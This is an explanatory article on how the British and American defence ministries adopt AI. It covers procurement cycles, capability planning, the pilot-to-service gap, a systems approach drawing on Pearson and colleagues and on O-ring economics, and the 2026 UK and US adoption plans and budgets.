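# Adopting AI in national defence: planning it as a whole system, and the institutional obstacles

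## How defence ministries buy and run technology

Adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in national defence means bringing AI into the routine work of a country's armed forces and defence ministry, and changing that work to suit it. This involves weapons, but also the data AI systems learn from, the computers they run on, the contracts for buying them, the tests they have to pass and the people who use them. Governments already spend heavily on this. Britain's 2025 Spending Review set aside £4 billion for autonomy, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that defence officials counted 378 uses of AI across their department in February 2026. Neither figure measures how many people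 rely on AI in their daily work, and ministries have found it harder to achieve that reliance than to buy or test AI.

Much of the public record comes from the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence (MOD) and the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since late 2025.

### What armed forces use AI for

Both ministries define AI broadly. The DoD defines it as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) gives a similar definition and describes possible uses from the "back office" to the front line. The term covers systems whose failures have very different consequences, so it helps to sort them into three families.

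Office tools do the paperwork that any large organisation produces. For example, a language model can condense a two-hundred-page logistics policy into one page. A bank could buy much the same product. When these tools make mistakes, staff usually have to redo some of the work.

Analysis and decision-support tools help people understand a situation and choose what to do. The best-known is Maven, which the DoD began in 2017. Its software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and, according to GAO, directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The British Army's ASGARD programme is another example. A person still makes the decision, but does so using information the software has selected.

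The third family is autonomous vehicles and weapons, where software moves a physical machine. The MOD's strategy cites Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton uncrewed jet that began flight tests in 2019 and that Russia claims has some degree of AI. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the same strategy lays out five:

- a human operates the machine;
- the system assists the operator;
- the system carries out pre-set tasks that the operator starts;
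- the operator selects an action, which the system performs under supervision in specified conditions;
- the system makes its own decisions within goals that humans have defined.

Some software fits more than one family. For example, software that recognises vehicles is decision support when an analyst uses it, but becomes part of a weapon when it steers a missile.

### Who does what

Most democracies divide responsibility for military technology in a similar way. Ministers decide policy and answer for it to the legislature, which approves the funding. Civil servants turn policy into plans and budgets. The army, navy and air force recruit and train people and use the equipment in combat. A procurement body writes the contracts, and companies design and build most of the technology.

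Britain reorganised its Ministry of Defence (MOD) in 2025, putting four officials in charge under the Defence Secretary, according to the MOD's statement to Parliament, *Defence Reform* (2025). The Permanent Secretary, the senior civil servant, runs policy and finance. The Chief of the Defence Staff commands the heads of the armed services, formally for the first time according to the National Audit Office's *Defence Reform*. That officer's headquarters holds the budgets for operations and for keeping forces ready. The National Armaments Director buys equipment and holds the investment budget. A fourth official looks after nuclear weapons and submarines. This division matters a good deal for AI because, broadly, one official pays to buy a system and another pays for the forces that will use it. The MOD's central AI office, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC), sits on the buying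 side.

The US Congress has much more control over the defence budget than the British Parliament does. The president must send Congress a budget request each year, and Congress can change it programme by programme, while Parliament approves broad totals. In January 2026, the members of Congress who write the defence spending bills also discouraged the defence department from moving money during the year without sufficient oversight, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026).

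Defence ministries are used to dealing with a few very large companies. According to CSIS, the MOD's ten biggest suppliers receive 39 percent of its procurement budget. But much of the AI talent works in start-ups and in specialist firms that built their businesses serving civilian customers.

### The British cycle

The MOD acquires equipment through a six-stage cycle known as CADMID: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, in-service and disposal. The cycle begins once the armed forces have stated a need. In defence, "acquisition" covers the whole life of the equipment, from first design to disposal.

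The purchase of a new minehunting ship starts with the concept stage, when staff set out what the navy has to be able to do and sketch ways of doing it, which might include a ship, a helicopter or a set of small robots. During assessment, they narrow the options and estimate the cost and risk of each. In demonstration, the chosen contractor develops the design and proves that it works. Manufacture follows, then decades in service with repairs and refits, and finally safe disposal of the hull. Senior officials generally approve the project before and after assessment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Acquisition Lifecycle* (2024). In the same guidance, the ministry describes the stages as typically linear but asks teams to keep looking back and ahead, so that they have a plan for disposal from the concept stage.

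The CADMID cycle works well when a buyer can set clear requirements that will not change. Peter Houghton, of the MOD's research laboratory, makes this point in *The concept of C2 as a capability* (2024), an MOD paper on command and control ("C2"). He classes CADMID as a "waterfall" process, in which each stage flows into the next. The cycle is also slow. CSIS reports that contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of six and a half years to award, though since April 2026 the MOD has offered a three-month fast lane for software, AI and off-the-shelf products.

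### The American sequence

The United States divides the work into three parallel processes. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, summarises them as identifying a needed system, establishing a budget and acquiring the system.

Procurement starts with a requirement, a formal statement of what the forces need. For about two decades, a process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System validated these statements for all the services. The Pentagon moved to abolish it in 2025, as Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process* reported, and the individual services now have more say over their own requirements.

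The budget process dates from 1961, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up a system to link spending to strategy. It produces the department's part of the president's annual budget request and a five-year spending plan, the Future Years Defense Program. The plan that accompanied the 2026 budget runs to 2030 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Acquisition, which covers development, testing and production, begins only after this budgeting. The department pays for development and production from separate appropriations, and a programme must move from one to the other at a formal decision point called Milestone C.

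In the United States, a project that is fully accepted into this system becomes a program of record, with its own approved, continuing budget line. RallyPoint's *Rare birds an Osprey for the Arctic* quotes a glossary entry from the Defense Acquisition University, the DoD's school for its buyers, that ties the term to funding across the five-year plan. Congress still votes on the money each year, so funding is not guaranteed, but a program of record starts each budget round with a place in the plan and an office to defend it. Other projects have to find a new sponsor whenever their funds run out.

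Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that major American weapons programmes take 12 years on average, and that GAO's auditors suspect the true figure is higher because some programmes have stopped updating their delivery dates. One cause is the budget process, which GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) faults for making officials secure long-term money before they know what the military needs.

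### How AI differs from a ship or a tank

Both systems rest on the assumption that a ministry can describe what it wants, wait several years for it, and then own a product that changes little. That assumption is wrong for AI in several ways.

An AI system's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code, so a model that learned to spot tanks from photographs of summer fields may miss them under snow. A buyer who wants to fix this needs the right to use the training data and alter the model. The MOD's standard contract terms on intellectual property date from an era of patents and technical drawings, as CSIS points out, and are not suited to securing either right.

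A model's accuracy can also fall after delivery, even though nobody has changed the model, when the enemy changes its camouflage or the fighting moves to another region. Engineers call this drift. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The six-month figure is illustrative and not based on a measured case, but the mechanism is well understood.

Developers may retrain a model every few weeks, and each new version can behave differently from the one that passed its tests. The MOD's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, therefore requires monitoring in use and new checks whenever someone modifies a model. A team that retrains, tests and releases a model within the same month is in CADMID's demonstration, manufacture and in-service stages at the same time.

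The contrast between AI and other military equipment can be overstated. Frigates get new radars, and armour that stopped the missiles of 1990 may not stop today's. But with AI, the change is faster and harder to see. When a model begins to miss one vehicle in five, there is no visible sign of it, as there is when a ship rusts.

### Why equipment is not a capability

A purchase is only one part of what a ministry needs. The British armed forces call the power to get something done a "capability", and they call its ingredients the defence lines of development. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Lines of Development analysis with MODAF* (2009) lists eight, along with interoperability, the ability to work with other forces and systems, which applies to all of them. The ministry has withdrawn that note, but Houghton's 2024 paper contains the same list.

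Suppose an infantry battalion receives forty small reconnaissance drones. The drones are excellent, but nobody in the battalion has learned to fly them, and nobody has cleared a radio frequency for the video link. They stay in a store room and do nothing to improve the battalion's reconnaissance.

| Line of development | What the battalion needs |
|---|---|
| Training | A course for operators, and hours to practise |
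| Equipment | The drones and their controllers |
| Personnel | Soldiers whose job includes flying them |
| Information | A cleared radio frequency, and a link that carries the video to whoever needs it |
| Concepts and doctrine | An agreed way of using drones in an attack or on patrol |
| Organisation | A place in the battalion for the drone team, and a commander who tasks it |
| Infrastructure | Charging points, storage and somewhere legal to fly |
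| Logistics | Batteries, spare parts and repairs |

Buying forty more drones would do nothing for this battalion, whereas a training course and a frequency might do a great deal.

The MOD has long known this but has struggled to act on it. Houghton describes a 1997 workshop where colleagues asked the Chief of Defence Procurement who was responsible for making all the other changes that a new capability needs. The chief replied that the procurement organisation was responsible only for equipment, which was a fair description of its role but left the question unanswered. Houghton finds much the same problem in 2024. Responsibility for the different lines is spread across many parts of defence, and the only people with authority over all of them are too senior to manage any single capability.

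Houghton argues that a complete specification written in advance will be wrong somewhere, particularly for decision-support tools, because nobody can fully predict the result when people, procedures and software interact. Houghton would leave parts of a command system open and learn from how staff use it, including from their workarounds, but accepts that users given too much freedom might cross legal or ethical lines.

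### From invention to adoption

Announcements about military AI often fail to distinguish five events. Invention happens when someone first makes a technology work, and purchase happens when a ministry signs a contract for it. In a trial, a unit uses the technology for a limited time to find out whether it helps. Fielding happens when the ministry issues it to units for regular use, with support and permission to run it. Adoption happens when the intended users rely on it routinely and have changed their work to suit it. The order can vary, since a ministry may try a product before paying for it, or buy licences for thousands of staff without a trial.

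A British case shows how easily these labels are misapplied. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade, on a large annual exercise, used a machine-learning tool that processed data about terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The Ministry of Defence reported a significant saving in planning time, with plans at least as good as the human team's, but gave no figures. It also called this the first use of AI on a British Army operation, although by the definitions above it was a trial. Its success does not show whether any brigade plans that way today.

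Many projects stop at the pilot-to-service gap, where a successful trial fails to win the money, contract or owner needed for regular use. People in the field usually call this the "valley of death". The technology may have worked as its developers promised, but the trial budget has run out, the unit that liked the tool has no funds to buy it, and the procurement body has no approved requirement that would allow it to buy the tool.

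*Execution Flexibility and Bridging the Valley of Death*, from George Mason University's Center for Government Contracting, links the American gap to officials' shrinking freedom to move money once a budget is in force. Congressional appropriators reply that sudden transfers also cause delays, because they disrupt the programmes that lose money and the companies that supply them. Britain is trying a standing fund. The Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* describes £100 million for Project FRONTIER AI, which is meant to be a lasting route for decision-support applications across defence.

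## What a systems approach to AI adoption is

A systems approach to AI adoption means planning around how all the connected parts behave together, instead of looking at each part or project alone. The British authors Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018) made an early case for treating military AI this way in *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, presented at an academic symposium in October 2018. They asked what was stopping the MOD from benefiting fully from AI and found that much of the problem lay outside the algorithms.

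Pearson worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm. Jolley worked at the technology company IBM, and Evans at a doctoral centre in Britain's Defence Academy. They say the views in the paper are their own. They ran no experiments and measured no programmes, so the paper's value depends on how well it organises the problem, and evidence for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

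### Drawing the boundary

Planners using this approach first decide what counts as the system, a choice Pearson and colleagues regard as fundamental. They include everything the ministry needs to deploy AI software and get some use out of it, whereas a team building software to spot vehicles in drone video would naturally include only the software and perhaps the drone. A planner who leaves out the drone's support contract will not budget for changing it.

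The idea comes from "boundary critique", a method of questioning where planners draw a system's boundaries. *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) sets out twelve questions, each with one version about how things are and another about how they ought to be. The three questions about control ask who makes the decisions, which conditions of success that person controls, and which they do not. The head of a military AI office, for instance, might control a trial budget but have no say over the posting rules that move a trained officer to another job after two years. If the office ought to control something and does not, fixing that is one of the plan's first tasks.

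Ulrich and Reynolds also warn that every boundary leaves something out and serves some people better than others. Several of their questions concern people who are affected by a system but have no say in it. Pearson and colleagues invoke the principle but do not work through such questions. They describe defence as a "system of systems", which is true but does little to help a planner decide where to draw the boundary.

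### The AI value train

Pearson and colleagues place a reference model, which they call the AI value train, inside the boundary. It starts with data (especially labelled data), computing power and affordable software tools. People with the right know-how combine these into an algorithm. The ministry then has to deploy the algorithm in a working system. The last step, and the only one that brings a benefit, is for the forces to gain some advantage from using it. Pearson and colleagues call the model a "strawman", meaning a draft for others to criticise, and hope it will give people who each see one part of the problem a common picture of the whole.

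Three pressures make the train harder to run:

- Information technology changes quickly.
- Nobody knows where or against whom the forces will next fight, so designers must choose between a system that copes with many kinds of operation and one that suits a single kind very well.
- Money is short.

The paper concludes that the ministry needs to be able to keep changing its AI systems quickly and cheaply. It argues that a permanent information lead over opponents is unrealistic, and that it would be better to have forces that can build a lead when and where they need one.

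They then separate what AI could not yet do for the armed forces from what it could. Their list of immature uses includes combat decisions where a mistake would be very costly, operations against an enemy trying to deceive the software, and missions in new places with little training data. AI also had to link forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, and to work across coalitions whose members trust one another to different degrees. Near the front, it had to run on small computers with unreliable radio links. They call all of these open research questions and fear that overselling AI would lead to disillusionment.

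Some items on that list are now out of date. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former US Army aviation officer, describes American staff using frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, to help process targets. Other items have held up better. The study also reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

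The near-term uses were ones that any large organisation might have, such as logistics and maintenance. Pearson and colleagues argue that, for many of these, the ministry was held back by a lack of accessible data, skilled people and a way of working with software suppliers quickly enough, rather than by a lack of tools or computing power. They add that AI changes staff's daily work, so the ministry has to develop and test new working practices along with the technology, under a senior champion who will take difficult decisions. The claim about what held the ministry back is the most useful in the paper because it identifies some parts as more pressing than others, though Pearson and colleagues offer no figures for it.

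Their six conditions for success are:

1. research on future solutions, aimed at known problems and clearly defined uses;
2. early work on achievable uses, where the algorithms and computers are mature and the data exist, to show a benefit;
3. more defence data that people can use outside the project that collected them;
4. more know-how, through centres of excellence and a larger pool of experts;
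5. a network of software suppliers that can work at the breadth and pace defence needs;
6. governance, and a way of joining the supply of software to the supply of the ships, aircraft and vehicles that carry it.

The recommendations follow from these. The ministry should exploit near-term opportunities while keeping later expansion in mind. It should concentrate on data, know-how and relationships with suppliers, and prepare to act on a larger scale by continuing research and testing new ways to supply software across its fragmented computer networks. Pearson and colleagues do not rank the six conditions or explain how a ministry would know it had met one.

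### A project that passes its trial and then stops

Most organisations plan project by project. Each project has a goal, a budget and an end date, and its managers are responsible for what falls within those limits. An invented example shows how this can leave a good tool stuck between pilot and service.

An army workshop wants to predict gearbox failures in its armoured vehicles. A small team gets six months of funding and works with 40 vehicles at one base. A helpful engineer at the maintenance contractor exports the repair records by hand. The software flags 17 of the 20 gearboxes that later fail, and the team recommends using it on all 600 vehicles in the fleet.

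The contractor's managers then point out that the support contract gives the ministry no right to the repair records, and quote an unbudgeted price for them. Meanwhile, the trial money has run out. The brigade that hosted the trial does not manage the fleet's maintenance. The headquarters that does never asked for the tool and has nobody to retrain it, and two years later mechanics are still replacing gearboxes only after they break.

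The project met its goal, because its goal was working software. Neither obstacle is far-fetched. Pearson and colleagues note that older support contracts often make no provision for sharing equipment data with the rest of defence. Dstl's *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), a short guide based on the laboratory's experience of research projects, calls data access "an amazingly frequent blocker". The guide divides AI work into nine blocks:

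- data, algorithms, platforms and integration, which make up the system itself;
- advantage, consent and confidence, which cover the reasons for building it, permission to do so and trust in the result;
- enterprise and expertise, which support all the others.

Each block comes with questions, several of which would have exposed the gearbox project's problems in its first week. Is the team allowed to use the data? How will the new capability move from development to live use? Where in the organisation will it fit, and who will maintain it?

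A careful project manager might ask these questions without systems theory, but a single project can seldom afford to act on the answers. Renegotiating the support contract might cost more than the gearbox tool would save. The new contract would also help later tools for engines and for ordering spare parts, but those savings do not appear in the gearbox team's accounts. Each team therefore has good reason to leave the contract alone, and each project stalls at the same point. Somebody with a wider budget has to add up the benefits, which is why Pearson and colleagues want data to be available beyond project boundaries.

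Canada's Department of National Defence gives a similar reason for opening a central AI office in 2024. Its *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) says that AI projects had already started across the organisation, but expanding them required stronger coordination. This is the department's own explanation and does not show that the office has succeeded.

### Why mending one part can achieve so little

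Suppose that an AI tool reaches routine use only if five conditions all hold: usable data, suitable computers, a workable contract, trained users and an owner with a budget. If each condition holds or fails independently of the others, the chance of success is the five probabilities multiplied together. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
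|---|---|---|
| All five conditions at 0.8 | 0.8⁵ | 0.33 |
| One perfected, the others still at 0.8 | 1 × 0.8⁴ | 0.41 |
| All five raised to 0.9 | 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |
| Four at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 0.9⁴ × 0.2 | 0.13 |
| The same, with one of the strong conditions perfected | 1 × 0.9³ × 0.2 | 0.15 |
| The same, with the weak condition raised to 0.9 | 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |

When success depends on five conditions that each look quite safe, the chance of meeting all five can still be only one in three. Perfecting one condition raises that chance to 41%, while modestly improving all five raises it to 59%. If one condition is very weak, however, it is better to concentrate on that condition than to spread the effort evenly. Perfecting a strong condition then adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success, while fixing the weak one adds 46.

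This is because a small improvement in one condition raises the chance of success by that improvement multiplied by the other four probabilities. In the lopsided case, improving the weak condition by one percentage point adds about 0.66 of a point to the chance of success, while improving a strong condition by the same amount adds about 0.15.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes this pattern. It is named after the part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Kremer models production as a series of tasks and gives each worker a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that the worker is expected to preserve. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the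 product or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value, so the model's logic also applies to conditions that a ministry only partly meets. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Similarly, a second set of computers would not have given the gearbox team its repair records.

Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can detect a mistake and stop before wasting more effort on a faulty item. Late mistakes do the most damage because they destroy everything earlier workers have added. The gearbox project failed late in this way because it had no owner. If the team had looked for an owner in the first week and found none, it would have lost a week's work instead of six months'.

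Kremer developed his model to explain wages and the gap between rich and poor countries, so applying it to a defence ministry is an analogy. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to automation and shows that automating one task changes the value of automating the rest, partly because workers can put the time saved into the remaining tasks. Organisations may therefore need to automate several tasks together or not at all, even while the machines improve smoothly. This result is theoretical, but it would help explain why better AI models do not automatically bring a steady rise in adoption.

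The weakest part of the illustration is its assumption that the conditions are independent. A determined minister may get the data released, the contract changed and the new post funded in the same month, while under an indifferent one all three may fail. If five conditions, each with a 0.8 chance of being met, were always met or missed together, the chance of success would be 0.8 instead of 0.33. Dependence can also lower the chance of success. When the same six specialists have to prepare the data and train the users, progress on one job slows the other, and the chance of finishing both can be lower than the product of the separate chances.

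The advice to fix the weakest part still holds if the conditions are not independent. When they are as strongly correlated as their probabilities allow, the chance of success equals that of the weakest condition. If four conditions each have a 0.9 chance of being met and a fifth has a 0.2 chance, the chance of success is 0.2, and improving any of the four would not raise it. A better reason to doubt the advice is that some conditions have substitutes. Dstl's guide suggests that a team without real data may be able to generate synthetic data if it understands the real data well enough.

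Some evidence from business suggests that changes work better together. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a study of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found that piecemeal changes brought little improvement in performance, while firms that adopted the full set of new practices did very well. Successful firms may have had more money for reorganising, so the study does not show that the changes caused the better performance. Information technology was an exception that weakens the case for a systems approach to AI, because it brought benefits even when firms introduced it by itself. Some AI tools may do the same. A program that summarises documents, for example, requires far fewer changes in the rest of the ministry than one that directs drones.

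### Finding the bottleneck

A planner who takes all this seriously may never start, because mapping the connections can become an endless project. The data depend on the contract, the contract depends on lawyers who understand AI, and hiring those lawyers depends on pay rules that another department controls. Long lists make this worse. Besides the six conditions and nine blocks, there are Steckler's eight overlapping barriers, which range from technical problems and military culture to politics and testing.

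CIMSEC's *Grassroots AI*, an article about the Royal Navy, proposes almost the opposite method. Small teams would deploy existing tools quickly and cheaply, learn from their failures and avoid writing "Discovery Reports". This is a sensible way to find out what works, and it would have produced the gearbox tool. But the article also calls for a seamless way to move the teams' projects into everyday use, which small teams cannot create themselves. Leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence promised staff such a route in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* in June 2026.

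Economists who advise developing countries have faced the same difficulty. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) considers governments with dozens of policies in need of reform. It calls reforming everything at once the "technically correct, but practically impossible strategy", because it requires complete knowledge of what is wrong and the power to fix it all. The usual alternative is to make whatever reforms are feasible and hope that each one helps, but when several things are wrong, correcting one can make another worse. For example, if import taxes protect both a finished product and its parts, cutting the tax on parts makes the finished product even more profitable and draws more resources into an industry that protection has already made too large.

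Similarly, a defence ministry that speeds up its buying but not its testing will either build up a queue of untested products or issue them unready. Steckler warns that units may leave unready equipment unused, or use it at greater risk to soldiers and their missions. Steckler would therefore modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, even though both slow adoption.

Hausmann and colleagues recommend looking for the most binding constraint, the one whose removal would do the most good. It may not be the problem that looks worst. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will achieve little in a country where few businesses want to invest. Similarly, replacing an office's very old computers achieves little while the office has no access to data. The method is to work backwards from the disappointing result through a tree of possible causes, ruling out branches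 as the evidence allows.

Studying the whole system need not paralyse a ministry, which can use the study to choose one or two things to fix and leave the rest alone for now. The boundary questions help keep the study short by separating what the planner can change from what the planner has to work around.

Organisations can sometimes cut a connection between their parts instead of managing it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb point out in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2021) that relying on AI predictions makes decisions vary more. For example, a unit that used to order spare parts every Tuesday may start ordering whenever the software expects a breakdown, and the depot has to cope. In their model, organisations whose parts work independently can absorb the variation more easily and so find AI easier to adopt, but they lose the benefits of working together. A larger stock at the depot would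 give the unit that independence, but would cost more to maintain.

The bottleneck will differ from one use of AI to another. Steckler argues that technical problems must be solved before any other obstacle matters, whereas Pearson and colleagues thought that tools and computing were mostly good enough. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Steckler's main example is the autonomous drone and theirs is office and support work. A ministry that looked for a single bottleneck across all its AI projects would probably misjudge many of them.

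Dstl suggests describing many projects in common terms to see which barriers are most widespread. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a simple count of barriers can be misleading. Projects that stop for lack of data never reach formal testing, so testing will look like a minor obstacle until the ministry has solved its data problem. The ministry therefore needs to repeat the count each time it removes a barrier.

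Critics might also object that none of this requires a grand plan, since a ministry can fix the data this year, the contracts next year and the training after that. Battisti, Rabbiosi and Colombo (2015) support this objection in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Complementarity in the Adoption of Technological and Organizational Innovations*, where they argue that firms may do best to adopt complementary innovations one after another, although the usual advice is to adopt them together. The arithmetic is also consistent with a gradual approach, since raising the five conditions from 0.8 to 0.9 one at a time increases the chance of success at each step, from 0.33 to 0.37, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52 and finally 0.59.

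In those figures, the first repair adds only four points and the last adds nearly seven, so a minister who judges the effort by its first year may cancel it just before the larger gains arrive. Early repairs can also deteriorate, as trained operators leave and data grow stale while the ministry is still negotiating its contracts.

The order therefore matters, and choosing it requires some knowledge of how the parts affect one another. *The Matrix of Change*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, offers managers a chart of how existing and planned working practices interact, so that they can see which transitions will be hardest and decide how fast to go and what to change first. The US DoD's Replicator Initiative shows what can happen when equipment is introduced before other changes. According to Steckler, it issued drones without changes to doctrine or organisation, and the units that received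 them had no guidance on how to use them.

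## How Britain and the United States plan adoption in 2026

In 2026 the British and American defence ministries issued AI plans that cover much more than equipment. The Department of War (2026) sent the American plan to its senior officials on 9 January, as a memorandum in the name of Secretary Pete Hegseth. The British plan began as a letter from the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence to all staff on 10 June, and a separate document covered the funding three weeks later. Both plans touch on most of the six conditions that Pearson and colleagues set out in 2018. The American plan has far more deadlines than the British one but far less detail about money.

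### The British letter

The Defence Secretary, John Healey, signed the letter with the four officials who run the MOD, including the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton. Together they had authority over every line of development, but they were also the people Houghton considered too senior to manage any single capability.

They listed 22 actions in four groups:

- **People and culture (11 actions).** These include better AI tools for everyone, a revised skills framework, AI in all major exercises, and a pipeline to turn successful local experiments into tools for the whole of defence.
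- **System advantage (seven).** The leaders want frontier models at every security classification, a faster way of buying from many suppliers, and tests that can quickly evaluate any model.
- **Data foundations (two).** One action is to speed up work on a "data mesh", which links separately managed stores of data so that staff can find and use them. The other is to integrate important sources such as personnel and financial records.
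- **Policy and doctrine (two).** The ministry will write a plan for updating doctrine and tactics, and assess how AI affects deterrence.

Only one of the 22 has a date: the leaders will encourage all staff to use AI and take existing training within the next year. None has a named owner. Some of the wording is cautious, with promises to "look to create" a new procurement model and to "aim" to provide frontier models as soon as possible.

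The leaders knew this was incomplete. They promised a fuller Defence Strategic Approach to AI, which would set out what the ministry would do and by when, with a detailed plan from each area of defence. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, said the document would come out later in the year. By early December the ministry did not appear to have published it.

The lack of named owners matters most for work that crosses the ministry's internal boundaries. A data mesh needs technical staff, most of whom work for the National Armaments Director, and data held by the army, navy and air force. The letter does not name anyone to settle a disagreement between the two sides about who pays to clean up the data. Such work can be assigned in advance, as CSIS does by attaching a responsible body and a lead time to each of its six recommendations for British AI procurement.

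Owners also matter because leaders leave. Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026) reported that Dan Jarvis had replaced Healey by 30 June. The ministry's chief digital and information officer retired in June, and an interim held the post until September, according to Markson's *New MoD chief digital and information officer named* (2026). Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer. Pearson and colleagues wanted a senior champion to take the difficult decisions, but a plan that depends on particular champions is vulnerable to such turnover.

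The new government did pursue some of the letter's aims. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe an agreement of 24 August that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy that followed a month later.

### The taskforce

The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or TF RAID, is the part of the British plan with the clearest owner. It reports directly to Knighton and has four tasks:

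1. combine intelligence from many sources quickly enough to support decisions;
2. build a picture of the electromagnetic environment, such as who is transmitting or jamming and where;
3. automate parts of military planning, starting with software agents at the Permanent Joint Headquarters;
4. develop swarms of uncrewed systems that use AI.

Knighton says the taskforce can bypass standard recruitment, sign contracts without several layers of approval and take problems straight to senior decision-makers. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* confirms that the taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls.

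These tasks are more ambitious than the early work Pearson and colleagues recommended, which was mainly in logistics and maintenance. Better models have made the intelligence and planning tasks much more realistic than they were in 2018. Swarms and jammed radio environments are harder, because an enemy will try to make the software fail. Knighton doubts that all four projects will succeed within months, and accepts that the taskforce alone will not prepare the whole organisation for AI.

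On launch day Knighton credited the taskforce with speeding up the delivery of AI models that detect objects underwater, but gave no figures. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* says success will be judged by operational advantage, not demonstrations. Operational advantage is the right criterion, but without a number or a baseline it will be hard to tell whether the taskforce has succeeded.

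Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean, told Coulter (*Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, 2026) that the ministry cannot match funding to users who have a real need. The investor Andy Bloxham called the taskforce credible but said it sits on top of a system "never designed for that pace". The taskforce's website invites companies to submit ideas but says this is not a procurement process, so a company with a good idea must still wait for a separate competition.

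Bloxham's point also applies to the exemptions. They help the taskforce's own projects, but an army division that takes over a finished planning tool has no exemption, so it needs an ordinary budget, support contract and security approval. Exemptions can show that the usual rules cause delay, but someone still has to change those rules for everyone else.

### The British money

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. It lists four investments specifically in AI:

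| Investment | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| TF RAID | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER AI and other enabling work | £100 million |
| AI to help land commanders make decisions | £80 million |
| AI to process underwater surveillance data | £20 million |

Together they come to £300 million, about 0.1% of the £298 billion the ministry expects to spend in that period. This greatly understates spending on AI, because much of it is inside larger programmes such as the Digital Targeting Web, a £1.8 billion project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Spending on a broader category, "AI and autonomy", rises from £380 million in the first year to £1.3 billion in the last, and totals about £3.6 billion. That figure also covers autonomy, so the real spending on AI lies somewhere between £300 million and £3.6 billion.

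The ministry also describes the sums as indicative and says it may defer or cancel programmes. Breaking Defense reported that the plan added £15 billion to earlier spending plans, though defence officials had reportedly wanted £28 billion.

One of the plan's financial rules could widen the pilot-to-service gap. After years of starting projects it could not afford, the ministry will now begin work on a new capability only when its most senior civil servant judges that the whole budget can cover it. The rule is sensible for frigates, but TF RAID will work in sprints of six to nine months, and there may be no money for a tool that succeeds in one of them because officials settled the budget before the tool existed. The plan includes a small contingency, but it is mainly for inflation and overruns. Parliament will get the first annual progress report by July 2027, so there will be little official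 evidence before then.

### The American memorandum

Hegseth organised the American plan around seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- **Swarm Forge** brings elite combat units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops software agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- **Ender's Foundry** improves simulations that use AI.
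- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
- **Project Grant** applies AI to deterrence, though the memorandum describes it too vaguely to show what it will produce.
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.
- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

Each project has a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organisation. The leaders report monthly to the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. They had six months to hold a first demonstration with the product's intended users. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to choose at least three of its own projects to follow the same approach.

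Hegseth intended the projects to produce common foundations, such as data access, computing and policies, as well as seven products. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) must use the projects to build these foundations and then share them with everyone else. This is one answer to the gearbox team's problem, since a project with the Deputy Secretary's attention can force through a data agreement that later projects can reuse.

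The most forceful orders concern data. Each military department had 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data. The CDAO can order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary. Hegseth also required the CDAO to make new AI models available within 30 days of their public release.

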